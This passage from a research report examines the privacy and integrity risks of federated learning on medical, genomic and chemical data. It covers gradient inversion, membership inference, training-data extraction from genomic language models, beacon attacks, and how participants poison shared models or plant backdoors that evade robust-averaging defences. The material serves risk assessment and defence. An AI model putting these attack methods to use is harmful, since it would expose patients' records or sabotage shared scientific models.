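| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, which locate objects in pictures | One photograph | Noise or weak colour |

The two ResNet18 variants have the same size and depth and differ only in the order of some operations inside each block. That difference, which few hospital managers would hear about, decided whether the images leaked. In another test, Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked their images in full once the researchers adapted the models to very small pictures. YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint image when the site computed its update in the mode normally used for running a finished model, not for training.

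An attack can fail because the update holds too little information or because the attacker searched badly. To tell which, Valadi's group started the attacker's search from the true image with some noise added. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, the final reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image, which suggests that the update contributed little. The group concluded that rebuilding images this way "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even when the update comes from a single image.

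Each test setting used only one target image, and the group chose the full-size photograph because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may have exposed that model's weaknesses more than the others'. They excluded attackers who have already learned what the private images tend to look like, although an earlier attack of that kind had rebuilt full-size photographs from a ViT-type model. They also warn against applying their conclusion to medical imaging, where small networks and low resolution resemble the set-ups that leaked. They consider it an open question whether the conclusion holds for other types of data.

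Five of the seven researchers in Valadi's group work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated-learning company, which gives them a commercial interest in a reassuring answer. The group published its attack code, so others can check the work. Guo's group, which is based at universities, reached a similar conclusion about images. They found that attacks needing no extra help perform poorly under realistic training, and that attacks built on image generators depend on too many other conditions to be much of a threat. Valadi's group says two more recent reviews support its view, including one by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, in *SoK*.

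Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, they present an attack that they say rebuilds data in realistic federated settings. Part of the dispute is about what a realistic attacker knows. An outsider who breaks into a server may know little about the images, while a hospital's research partner will have thousands of similar scans of its own.

Valadi and colleagues tested single updates, but in a small consortium the same institution usually sends one in every round, so repetition matters too. They list leakage through connections between rounds among the problems researchers still need to study.

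The image and text findings are compatible, since the type of data seems to make much of the difference. Valadi's group could not rebuild photographs from ViT-B/16, although it is a transformer like the language models from which attackers recovered text. Words come from a fixed list, so an attacker who picks the right one recovers it exactly, whereas getting an image roughly right yields only a blur. The image results are therefore not good evidence that a project training on text is safe, and the text results do not prove that hospital scans will leak.

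### When the server breaks the rules

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious server that sends out specially chosen weights. The server recovered exact rows of tables from large batches, and the attacker could use a mathematical check to confirm which rows were correct. The sites in their test trained on whatever weights the server sent. Guo's group consider such attacks impractical because sites can easily detect the tampering, and Valadi's group agree that sites can catch it. But detection protects only sites that inspect what they receive, and the rest are trusting the server, however large their batches are. The detection argument is also most convincing when the server changes the structure of the model, whereas Diana's group changed only the weights, and they cite other work on making tampering harder to detect. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning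 in Radiology Reports* defends testing against a fully malicious server because governance in international projects may be inconsistent and insiders may be a threat.

### The Swedish heart-failure project

Concern about gradient inversion has already affected a healthcare project. Sahlgrenska University Hospital and Region Halland, a health authority in western Sweden, wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Their records sat in separate systems, so they turned to federated learning, with support from AI Sweden, a national AI centre. Sweden's privacy regulator, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), joined them in a pilot to give legal guidance. According to IMY's public webinar slides, *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), the partners used no real personal data during the pilot.

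IMY published its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), on 15 March 2023. According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY concluded that the weights each provider trained might contain sensitive information, and that an attack, though not easy, could allow someone to reconstruct private information from another participant. The project ended without an extension, which Valadi's group attribute to the regulator's conclusion. One of them works at AI Sweden, so their account comes partly from the side that was disappointed by this outcome.

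The regulator had a reasonable point about this design, because with only two sites, each can work out the other's weights from the average. In a federation of ten hospitals, nine would have to collude to work out the tenth's weights.

It is less clear how much anyone could have rebuilt from those weights. The model would have trained on tables of patient data, which the image studies do not cover. Diana and colleagues report that honest-but-curious attacks on tables have produced noisy and incomplete records. More exact methods need a batch with fewer records than the table has columns, which is rare. An attacker also finds it hard to tell whether a rebuilt row is right, since a wrong blood pressure looks much like a correct one. *Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning*, a separate study by Osterberg Nilsson, Birr Engvall and colleagues,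 including Valadi, starts from the premise that updates can expose private data.

Valadi's group write that Swedish authorities have since come to treat federated learning increasingly as a way to share data responsibly, provided that each project assesses its own risks. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology in public administration. The government's instructions to that inquiry, *Integritetsbevarande metoder för en mer datadriven och samverkande förvaltning* (2025), had already cited a national AI commission's view that such methods are decisive for reconciling innovation with privacy. Neither document comes from IMY, so the shift is clearer in the government than in the regulator. IMY might still object to the heart-failure project if the two providers proposed it again unchanged.

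### Do these results carry over to biological sequences?

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no study that tried to rebuild DNA or protein sequences from a site's model updates, although they may have missed one.

Sequences are more like text than photographs because they are strings of letters from a small fixed alphabet. The text results should therefore be taken seriously, but attacks that work on one kind of text don't always work as well on another. *Position-Enhanced Gradient Attack (PEGA) on Medical Language Models* reports that the best existing attacks did less well on clinical notes because of the notes' specialised vocabulary and loose format, and it presents a new attack designed for them. Poor results from an existing attack may therefore be weak evidence of how well a purpose-built one would do.

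*Securing Genomic Data Against Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Environments* (Pathade and Patil, 2025) is the federated study closest to this question. It simulated a federation using synthetic genomic data and tested whether an attacker could tell which records were in the training set or infer their labels, but it did not try to rebuild a sequence. *Efficacy of federated learning on genomic data*, which used two large collections of human genomes, warns that model parameters may leak information and recommends extra protection, but it bases this warning on earlier work by others.

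*How Private Are DNA Embeddings? (2026)* is closer to this report's subject, but it examines embeddings rather than model updates. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to summarise a sequence. The study reconstructed DNA sequences from the embeddings of three genomic models (DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2), across 14 sequence lengths. The result is relevant to federations whose sites hold different data about the same patients, because those sites exchange similar intermediate results. We can infer little from it about ordinary federated training, in which each site sends changes to the model's weights.

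Small molecules, which chemists can describe as graphs with atoms as points and bonds as links, have had more attention. *FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient inversion on molecular datasets and rebuilt the graphs more accurately than earlier methods did. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) then reported the first exact recovery of graph data by an honest-but-curious server, including the links and the information attached to each point. These results matter to drug companies, whose trade secrets are often molecules. They do not transfer directly to MELLODDY, whose members trained on fingerprints instead of graphs and used secure aggregation.

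It is even harder to judge whether training records could be rebuilt from the federated OpenFold3 project's updates. Its sites trained on three-dimensional structures, which involve both sequences and positions in space, and took ten local steps before each update. Local steps clearly hindered the image attacks but only slightly hindered the text attacks, and no public test shows whether a structure model would behave more like an image model or a text model.

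The aggregator matters especially for dual-use data because it receives every site's updates, even though the sites keep their records apart. An intruder who copied the stored updates could work on them for years, using attacks developed after the training. The 2024 text attack improved greatly on what was possible a few years earlier, and the 2026 work improved on it again for long texts. A site that wants to keep a sequence secret for decades therefore can't rely on today's attacks failing, and has reason to insist that the aggregator never sees or stores its individual updates.

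## What can a finished model reveal about its biological training data?

Someone who never sees a model update may still get the finished model, or at least be able to query it, and that can be enough to learn something about the training records.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. For example, if the enzyme laboratory's model predicts the working temperature of a competitor's enzyme with unusual confidence, the competitor may suspect that the laboratory has measured that enzyme. The competitor doesn't get a new sequence.

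In extraction, an attacker tries to get the model to produce a training record that the attacker doesn't have. This works only if the model has memorised the record, and a model can memorise records that nobody ever manages to extract. An attacker can also infer that a record was in the training data without getting the model to produce any sequence, since a slight difference in the model's confidence may be enough.

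Federated learning stops neither attack, because both use the finished model, and the finished model depends on the records wherever they sat. The simplest federated scheme shows this exactly. Each site $k$ averages the gradients $g_i$ of its $n_k$ records, and the aggregator averages the sites in proportion to their size:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} g_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i$$

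The right-hand side is the gradient that a single computer would calculate from all $n$ pooled records. If federated and pooled training start from the same weights, they produce the same model apart from rounding, so the federated model leaks as much as the pooled one. When sites take many local steps between messages, the two models differ, but nothing in the procedure removes the traces of individual records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) write in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that techniques such as federated learning "provide no protection" against attacks on fully trained models.

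### Pooled DNA and genomic beacons

Geneticists ran into this problem long before anyone trained large models on genomes. Researchers studying the genetic causes of disease used to publish pooled figures, such as how common a variant was among 2,000 patients, and assumed that nobody could detect an individual in them.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that a person can be detected in a DNA mixture even if they supplied only a thousandth of it. They mixed DNA from known people and measured the mixtures at up to about 500,000 positions where people commonly differ. Such a small contribution barely changes the measurement at any one position, but the changes all lean towards that person's own variants and add up over hundreds of thousands of positions. In every mixture of more than 40 people,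 the test identified everyone present and wrongly flagged nobody. Simulations suggested that 10,000 to 50,000 positions would be enough. In mixtures of only two people, the test also flagged parents and children of those present, so a close relative's genome can be used in place of the person's own.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, responded the same year by moving pooled results from public to controlled access. Ten years later, it restored public access for most studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, wrote that the NIH knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible. This is somewhat reassuring, though anyone who succeeded would have little reason to report it. The NIH still allowed extra protection for studies of isolated populations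 or stigmatising traits.

Meanwhile, geneticists had begun to build beacons, which answer yes-or-no questions about a collection of genomes, such as whether anyone in it carries a given variant. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a standards body, introduced them so that researchers could find useful datasets before applying for access. Each institution keeps its genomes and sends out only the answers, so a network of beacons is a kind of federated analytics.

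Shringarpure and Bustamante (2015), in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, needed just 1,000 questions to detect one volunteer's genome in an existing beacon. How much a "yes" gives away depends on how rare the variant is and how many people the beacon covers. If a fraction $f$ of all gene copies in the population carry the variant, and the beacon covers $N$ people with two copies each, the chance that at least one of them carries it is

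$$1-(1-f)^{2N}$$

Suppose a variant appears on one chromosome copy in 1,000. A beacon of 50 people would return "yes" by chance only about 10% of the time, so a "yes" for a variant the attacker knows the target carries is fairly strong evidence that the target is in the beacon. With 5,000 people, the chance is above 99.99%, so a "yes" is almost no evidence. Shringarpure and Bustamante suggested a minimum size for beacons for this reason.

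GA4GH welcomed the paper in *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing*, but stressed that an attacker must already have the target's genome or that of a very close relative, which it called a "currently exceptional scenario". Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025) have since shown in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* that an attacker can learn a good deal without having any genome in advance. They partly rebuilt the genomes of all 50 people in a test beacon at 1,000 positions, scoring 70% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, against 45% for a simple baseline. Beacons that publish how common each variant is, as several do, were at much higher risk than those that answer only yes or no. A score of 70% leaves many errors, and the rebuilt genomes have no names attached, but the group could use them to test for the same people in other beacons.

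*The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to close the original gap by limiting how much statistical evidence each user of a Portuguese beacon can gather about each person in a restricted dataset. If a question would take a user past that limit, the beacon leaves the variant out of its reply. The method assumes that each user has one account and that users don't work together, and the operators keep the exact limit secret because colluding users could exploit it.

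Query limits work only while an operator controls access to the data. Anyone who holds a model's weights can query it as often as they like, and an ordinary federation gives the weights to every participant.

### What a drug-discovery model gives away

MELLODDY's researchers used membership inference to assess the risk to their own partners. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) studied the risk when a company trains a model by itself and then publishes it or offers it as a web service. Three of the five researchers worked at AstraZeneca. The team trained networks on four datasets to predict properties such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. They assumed an attacker who could see the model's raw output scores but not its weights, and who had a good idea of what kinds of molecules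 the company studied.

The blood-brain barrier model was trained on 859 molecules. Using a threshold strict enough to produce no false positives, the researchers typically identified between 9 and 26 of them, compared with about 2 expected by chance. For one typical model, they identified 23 molecules with a single attack and 53 by combining two attacks.

Models trained on larger datasets leaked less about their training data. On the two largest datasets, with 48,837 and 137,853 molecules, only one of the two attacks beat chance, and it was a different one for each dataset. This suggests that joint training has a modest benefit, since a model trained on ten companies' records probably reveals less about any single record than a model trained on one company's. Pooling the records would have the same benefit.

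Leakage also depended on how the researchers represented each molecule. Networks trained on graphs of atoms and bonds leaked about 66% less than networks trained on fingerprints or other representations, and they predicted just as well. On the two largest datasets, the attacks did no better than chance against the graph networks. MELLODDY trained on fingerprints, so a future consortium of that kind might reduce leakage by using graphs instead.

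The molecules that leaked were often the ones a company would most want to hide. In the typical blood-brain model, 21 of the 23 came from the rarer class. Across the larger datasets, molecules from the rarer class were up to 20 times easier to identify than the average molecule. The rarer class is often the valuable one in drug discovery, since most molecules a company screens do nothing useful.

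### How often a flag is right

Krüger's group tested their attack on a set of molecules, about half of which were in the training data. In a real attack, that share would usually be smaller.

Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and an attacker runs it on 100,000 candidates of which one in 1,000 is a member. There are 100 members, and the test flags 10 of them. There are also 99,900 non-members, and the test flags 999 of those. Of the 1,009 flags, 10 are right, or about one in 100. In general, if a share $p$ of candidates are members, and the test catches a share $t$ of members and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

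$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,a}$$

The test in this example closely resembles one in the drug-discovery study. When the researchers relaxed their threshold on the typical blood-brain model, they identified 100 of the 859 training molecules, or about 12%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Their test used equal numbers of training and non-training molecules, and 100 of the 110 molecules they flagged were from the training set. If only one candidate in 1,000 were from the training set, about one flag in 100 would be correct.

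Even the strict version, which raised no false alarms in testing, could do badly under those conditions. The test used about 900 outside molecules, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 1,000. If the rate were one in 1,000, fewer than three flags in 100 would be right.

Like the attack on MELLODDY's updates, this test is much better at confirming a suspicion than at searching a large catalogue for a company's secrets.

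### Patients whom the average hides

Researchers often summarize a membership test by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Knolle's group suspected that some people were at greater risk than this number indicates. They used seven large medical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of patients, so that every patient's data went into some models and not others. This let them measure how easy each patient was to detect. The attack was almost perfect for a small number of patients, even though it looked little better than guessing across all patients.

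Larger models lost more privacy. On a set of skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest, which was also the best at diagnosis. The researchers connect this with a theory that a model must fit unusual records closely to predict well on unusual cases. If so, some loss of privacy comes with the accuracy.

People from small groups within a dataset were often the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared among the most vulnerable records about 13 times as often as in the dataset as a whole, although the models were trained only to estimate breast density. Differential privacy, which limits how well any test can detect whether a record was in the training data, reduced the risk for every patient.

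Knolle and colleagues needed hundreds of models to measure each person's exposure, but a real attacker would have one target. So they also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using only one other public model, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. All of this work concerns models that classify medical records. They suggest running the same audit on generative models, but have not done so because it would take a lot of computing. Their results and Krüger's still suggest that a low average score is weak evidence about the rarest records in a biological dataset.

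### Genomic language models

A genomic language model trains on DNA much as a chatbot trains on text, by predicting missing or upcoming letters. Some can generate long new sequences.

Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, measured memorisation by planting test strings in training data. They took 1,000 DNA sequences of 256 letters each, either from sources such as baker's yeast and a laboratory bacterium or generated at random. They added 100 random strings of 64 letters, repeated 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. The researchers trained four models on the combined data and checked how many planted strings they could recover.

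| Model | Weights | Planted strings recovered | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15%, however often repeated | 0.71–0.74 |
| HyenaDNA | 14 million | 18–40% when repeated 20 times | 0.73–0.74 |
| SimpleDNALM, built for the study | 13 million | 8–12% when planted once, 88–100% when repeated 20 times | 0.72–0.76 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 100% among real DNA, 63–69% among random DNA | 0.70–0.79 |

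Every string planted among real DNA could be recovered from Evo, by far the largest model, even those that appeared only once. Evo memorised them even though the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest unchanged. Planted strings were hardest to recover from DNABERT-2, yet it still predicted them much better than unseen DNA. An auditor who tried only to recover strings would have underestimated how much DNABERT-2 had retained.

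The conditions favoured memorisation, since the 900 planted copies made up nearly half of the 1,900 entries in each training set. The researchers also knew which strings to look for. Their figures suggest that "recovered" overstates the result. One measure gives the effective number of letters a model is choosing between at each position, from 1 (certainty) to 4 (pure guessing). Evo scored about 2.5 on the strings planted among real DNA, whereas a model that had fully memorised a string would score close to 1. The 100% therefore probably reflects Evo's ranking of the true string above the alternatives, which is easier than writing it out for someone who has never seen it. Nemecek and colleagues also leave open whether real sequences would behave like random ones.

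In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for real training records in a released model, the smaller version of Evo's successor, Evo 2. It was trained on a public collection of more than 8.8 trillion letters. They focused on viruses that infect bacteria and plasmids, which are small loops of DNA found in bacteria. They had the model generate millions of sequences, narrowed them to 888 groups of candidates, and compared these with part of the training data.

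| Test | Groups that passed |
|---|---|
| Selected as candidates | 888 |
| At least 500 letters match a training record, 99% or more identical | 85 |
| The match is to a single record and is not just repetitive DNA | 22 |
| No relative at least 99% identical, in a separate part of the data, could explain it | 11 |
| No relative at least 98% identical could explain it | 4 |

The longest match was 5,000 letters, the full length of the model's output. The later checks matter because related organisms share long stretches of DNA. A model that writes 500 letters of a viral genome may have learned them from the virus's close relatives, whereas a model that writes 500 letters of a particular private email must have seen that email. The four groups that passed the last check came from only two places in the data, and three of them came from overlapping parts of the same viral genome.

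These counts could be too high or too low because the researchers searched only part of the training data. They may have missed some matches, and some of the "single" records may have had copies elsewhere. Their smaller test on messenger RNA found one 531-letter match to a single record.

The study also shows the base-rate problem in practice. The researchers tested whether a score often used to find memorised text could pick out the 39 genuine matches among 11,100 attempts. The score had a seemingly good AUC of 0.83, but at its best setting, only 16 of the 841 attempts it flagged were genuine, less than 2%.

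The two studies suggest that a model trained on a huge public dataset reveals little of any one record, while a model trained on a small, specialised dataset may reveal much more. Nemecek's group cite earlier work that found the same pattern in ordinary language models. Membership tests barely beat guessing on models trained on enormous collections, but worked better on models trained further on a small, specialised dataset. A few institutions that continue training a public model on their scarce private data are in the second situation. The federated OpenFold3 project did this with 20,167 structures, although a model that predicts structures may behave differently from one that generates DNA.

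### A patient's genome and a pathogen's

Someone who runs a membership test already has the record, so the test can reveal only whether that record was in the dataset. For a patient, membership alone may be sensitive. Knolle and colleagues describe a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to a treatment, where membership reveals that a person has cancer. If a model was trained on a cross-section of the public, membership may reveal nothing of interest.

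Nemecek's group point out that a leaked genome, unlike a password, cannot be replaced, that a few hundred variants are enough to identify most people, and that parents, siblings and children share much of what leaks. Oliveira and colleagues consider revealing that someone's genome is in a beacon to be a breach of privacy in itself.

NIH has responded by treating some models like data. Under its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative model trained on the agency's controlled-access human genomes counts as a derivative of those data. Researchers may share it only with collaborators whom the agency has also approved, and they may not keep it when the project closes. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH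 asked how to prevent such models from leaking data. The sharing rule does not depend on where the training happened, so a federation that trained a generative model on these genomes would need approval for every site that received the weights.

Pathogens have no privacy to protect, and anyone testing whether a model was trained on a particular pathogen sequence must already have that sequence. If it came from a public archive, a positive result reveals almost nothing. A positive result reveals more when the dataset is confidential, because it might show what an institution has been working on. If the dataset contained only variants that laboratory tests had found to be unusually dangerous, a positive result would also reveal that the sequence was dangerous, much as membership in a cancer dataset reveals a diagnosis.

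Extraction would matter more here because it could give an attacker a sequence they did not have. This concern applies only to unpublished records, since anyone can download the rest. The attacker would also have to work out which outputs were real. Mao and colleagues could do this because the training data were public; of their 888 candidate groups, 803 did not closely match any record they searched. An attacker targeting a private dataset could not check outputs against the training data.

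The rules for models trained on patients' genomes may not extend to models trained on pathogen genomes. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a new policy on controlled-access data and changes to its genomic data sharing policy. According to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, the revised genomic policy would cover only human data.

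## What can a dishonest participant do to a shared model?

The attackers described so far only read what a federation produces, either an update or the finished model. A participant can also change the model, because its updates alter the weights that everyone else receives. Doing this maliciously, known as poisoning, threatens the model's integrity, meaning whether it does what its owners think it does.

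Some attackers want to make the model worse for everybody. In the enzyme federation, a laboratory could train on false temperatures until the shared predictions were too poor to use. Other attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model predict badly only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen. For instance, the model might overrate the heat resistance of one family of enzymes. The other laboratories could miss the error when they test the model on their own enzymes, because few or none of those belong to that family.

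A dishonest site can do more to a shared model by fabricating an update than by training on corrupted records, because some updates could never result from training on any records, real or false.

If the laboratories pooled their data, a curator could compare measurements of the same enzyme and ask about the odd ones. A federation gives up that check because it keeps each site's records private, even from people who might notice that they are wrong. Few software packages make up for this. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated-learning platforms, 11 of which include no protection against poisoning.

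### The first federated backdoors

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced direct tampering with updates as a form of attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They planted backdoors in an image classifier and a next-word prediction model. The image backdoors made the classifier mislabel cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, without anyone having to alter the photographs afterwards.

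A single dishonest participant, taking part in a single round, planted a backdoor that immediately worked every time. Later rounds of honest training tend to gradually remove a backdoor, but an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could keep it in place without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, eight dishonest participants who wrote their own updates made a backdoor work half the time. Attackers who only corrupted their training data needed 400 participants to get the same result.

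The group also argued that an attack need not work every time to be dangerous, and counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for even one round. That standard is reasonable for a phone keyboard that updates constantly, but for a biological model that a consortium trains once and uses for years, the final version matters most.

### How much survives realistic conditions?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that many poisoning studies had made things too easy for the attacker. Some assumed that attackers controlled a quarter of all participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The group, half of whom worked at Google, considered it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.1% of participants when corrupting data and 0.01% when tampering with updates.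 They studied only attacks meant to make a model worse in general, not backdoors.

The table gives the model's accuracy when the server used plain averaging with no defence.

| Task | No attack | Corrupted data from 0.1% of participants | Tampered updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

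The paper's results section gives different figures for the handwriting task, with losses of about 5 points from corrupted data and 2 from tampering, so the numbers are best treated as approximate. The group calls this "highly robust". That description fits the corrupted-data results, but nine points on the shopping records is a large loss for one participant in 10,000 to cause. Simple defences reduced the losses to about one point or less.

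Backdoors have also turned out to be less dependable than early work implied. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, checked the code behind several published attacks and found mistakes. One attack became much weaker once they corrected an error. Another study had tested its backdoor on the same data used to plant it, and an error in a third attack's code had badly weakened the defence it was tested against.

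Chen's group then tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them dishonest, and the server picked 10 at random each round. In the idealised test, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the data. On a table of hospital stays, one attack designed around rare inputs stayed effective, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, one attack did well at a particular setting but greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which its operators would notice. Several attacks still worked on images and text, even though the attackers could not choose when to take part.

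#### A few institutions instead of many phones

This is reassuring largely because a server training on phones rarely picks the same one twice. Chen's group calculate that if the server picks 10% of participants each round, a given attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. In a consortium of laboratories, every site normally joins every round, so that chance is 100%.

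Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 institutions, with a small share of corrupted data either spread among them or concentrated in a few. The corrupted data had no effect, even with plain averaging, because the honest sites outweighed the bad ones. But the result may not hold for a group as small as the five companies that trained OpenFold3 together, where each company is 20% of the federation, compared with 2% for each site in the simulation.

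They didn't test institutions that tamper with their updates. They argue that tampering is unlikely because the members have signed contracts, professionals maintain their software, and a saboteur would risk prosecution. MELLODDY's researchers made a similar argument about their ten drug companies, which all wanted a good model. Both arguments depend on who the members are, so a consortium would have to make them again each time it admitted a new one.

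None of these studies poisoned a model of sequences, protein structures or molecules. The closest data they used were the hospital table and a set of medical images, discussed below.

### Defences, and the honest site with unusual data

Most defences change how the server combines the updates. Suppose five enzyme laboratories count equally, and for one weight in the model they send changes of +0.1, +0.1, +0.2, +0.2 and −3. The plain average is −0.48, so one laboratory has reversed the direction of the change that the other four sent. The median, the middle value when the five are in order, is +0.1, and it would stay there however negative the last value became. Such methods are called robust averaging.

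Another approach is to limit the size of each update. If $u$ is a site's update, $\lVert u \rVert$ its overall size and $\tau$ the limit, the server uses

$$u' = u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

which shrinks an oversized update and leaves the rest alone. With a limit of 0.5 in the example, −3 becomes −0.5 and the average is +0.02. The fifth laboratory still has some influence, but no more than the limit allows.

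A site can also gain influence by overstating how many records it has, since the usual average gives larger datasets more weight. Dao's group note that some versions therefore count every site equally. That removes the advantage of lying about size, but a laboratory with 100 records then has as much influence as one with 600.

All of these methods treat an unusual update as suspicious. The fifth laboratory might be cheating, or it might be the only one studying enzymes from hot springs. If it is honest, the median discards the knowledge it was invited to contribute, which the other four could not have learned on their own.

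Shejwalkar's group compared the methods on photographs spread unevenly among 1,000 honest participants. Plain averaging and the size limit both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that Krum made their backdoor attack stronger.

Uneven data also weaken the defences against attacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations. The table shows part of their results on handwritten digits, averaged over eight attacks meant to degrade the model. Without an attack, accuracy was about 97% on even data and 94% on uneven data.

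| How the server combines updates | Sites hold similar data | Sites hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Size limit | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Comparison with a trusted dataset | 95.4% | 88.3% |

They conclude that there are "almost no robust defense methods" when sites hold different data. This matters for biology, where institutions usually federate because each has data the others lack.

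Zhang's group also found that when sites took many training steps between messages, attempts to degrade the model did less damage, but most backdoors worked better. A consortium that uses long local training to protect its records from reconstruction could therefore make itself more vulnerable to backdoors.

The method that held up best gives the server a small, clean dataset, and the server trusts updates that point in the same direction as training on that dataset. *XFED* (2026) also found that this method helped in a simulated federation of institutions. But somebody has to supply the dataset, and Dao and colleagues object that this contradicts the privacy that federated learning promises. With dual-use data, the aggregator would hold the kind of records that the design was supposed to keep from it.

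#### Checking the contributors

A federation can try to identify who sends bad updates instead of softening their effect. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes such a system for hospitals that train together without a central server. A small committee of peers compares the size and direction of each update with those of the others it holds. The members publish their votes and the numbers behind them so that anyone can redo most of the calculation. This is meant to catch hospitals that vote against a rival's honest work.

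The group tested it on PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images, against five poisoning attacks. They measured precision, the share of flagged updates that were malicious. When the hospitals held different kinds of images, precision was 49% higher than with the better of two existing systems. This is a relative gain, so a precision of 40% would rise to about 60%, and about four in ten flags would still be wrong.

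Abed and colleagues' design permanently removes a hospital only for misconduct that the public log proves, such as copying another hospital's update. It temporarily suspends a hospital whose updates merely look odd, because if an honest hospital were expelled, the shared model would lose its data.

Hardware or cryptography can also certify that a site ran the agreed training program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit of such certificates with a weather report. A certificate can show which website the report came from, but not whether it is raining. In a federation, a certificate could stop a site from writing its own update, but a site that trained on false records would still pass. The certificate would therefore limit an attacker to training on false records, a weaker method that needed 400 participants instead of eight in Bagdasaryan's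 test.

### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Nearly all of these defences require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents by showing the server only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that this makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to the site that sent it. The server also can't calculate the median of the updates from their sum.

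Removing secure aggregation exposes the records to the attacks on individual updates described earlier. The defences in Dao's benchmark assume a trustworthy server that sees every update unencrypted. In the hospital system without a server, the committee members see one another's updates, so each hospital has to trust several peers instead of one aggregator.

In MELLODDY, the secure aggregation that hid whose compound was in the model would also have hidden a company that sent corrupted updates.

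Each site can check the shared model without seeing the updates by testing it on its own records after every round. This should reveal a general decline in performance but probably not a backdoor, unless the site happens to hold the inputs that trigger it. Bagdasaryan's group also tried a version of differential privacy that limits how much any one participant can change the model. It partly held back their attack but made the model less accurate at its main task. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe how hard it is to add enough noise to weaken an attack without spoiling the model's ordinary answers.

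If the members of a consortium with dual-use data trust one another but not the server's operator, hiding the updates makes sense. If they have a reliable operator but know little about one or two members, they may prefer to let the operator inspect the updates.

### Sabotage is not theft

Poisoning changes how a model behaves, whereas leakage reveals the data that went into it. Either can happen without the other, but some research, including *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), links poisoning to greater leakage through membership inference.

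A participant that only wants what the model has learned needs neither kind of attack, because it receives the shared model in every round and sabotage would damage that model. Abed and colleagues describe free riders, who pretend to train and send in random or repeated weights to collect the finished model. Their system can identify free riders who copy or replay an update exactly. But a participant that trains honestly and then misuses the model breaks no rule that these defences can check. Robust averaging might even help such a participant by ensuring it gets a good model.

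### Models that watch for misuse

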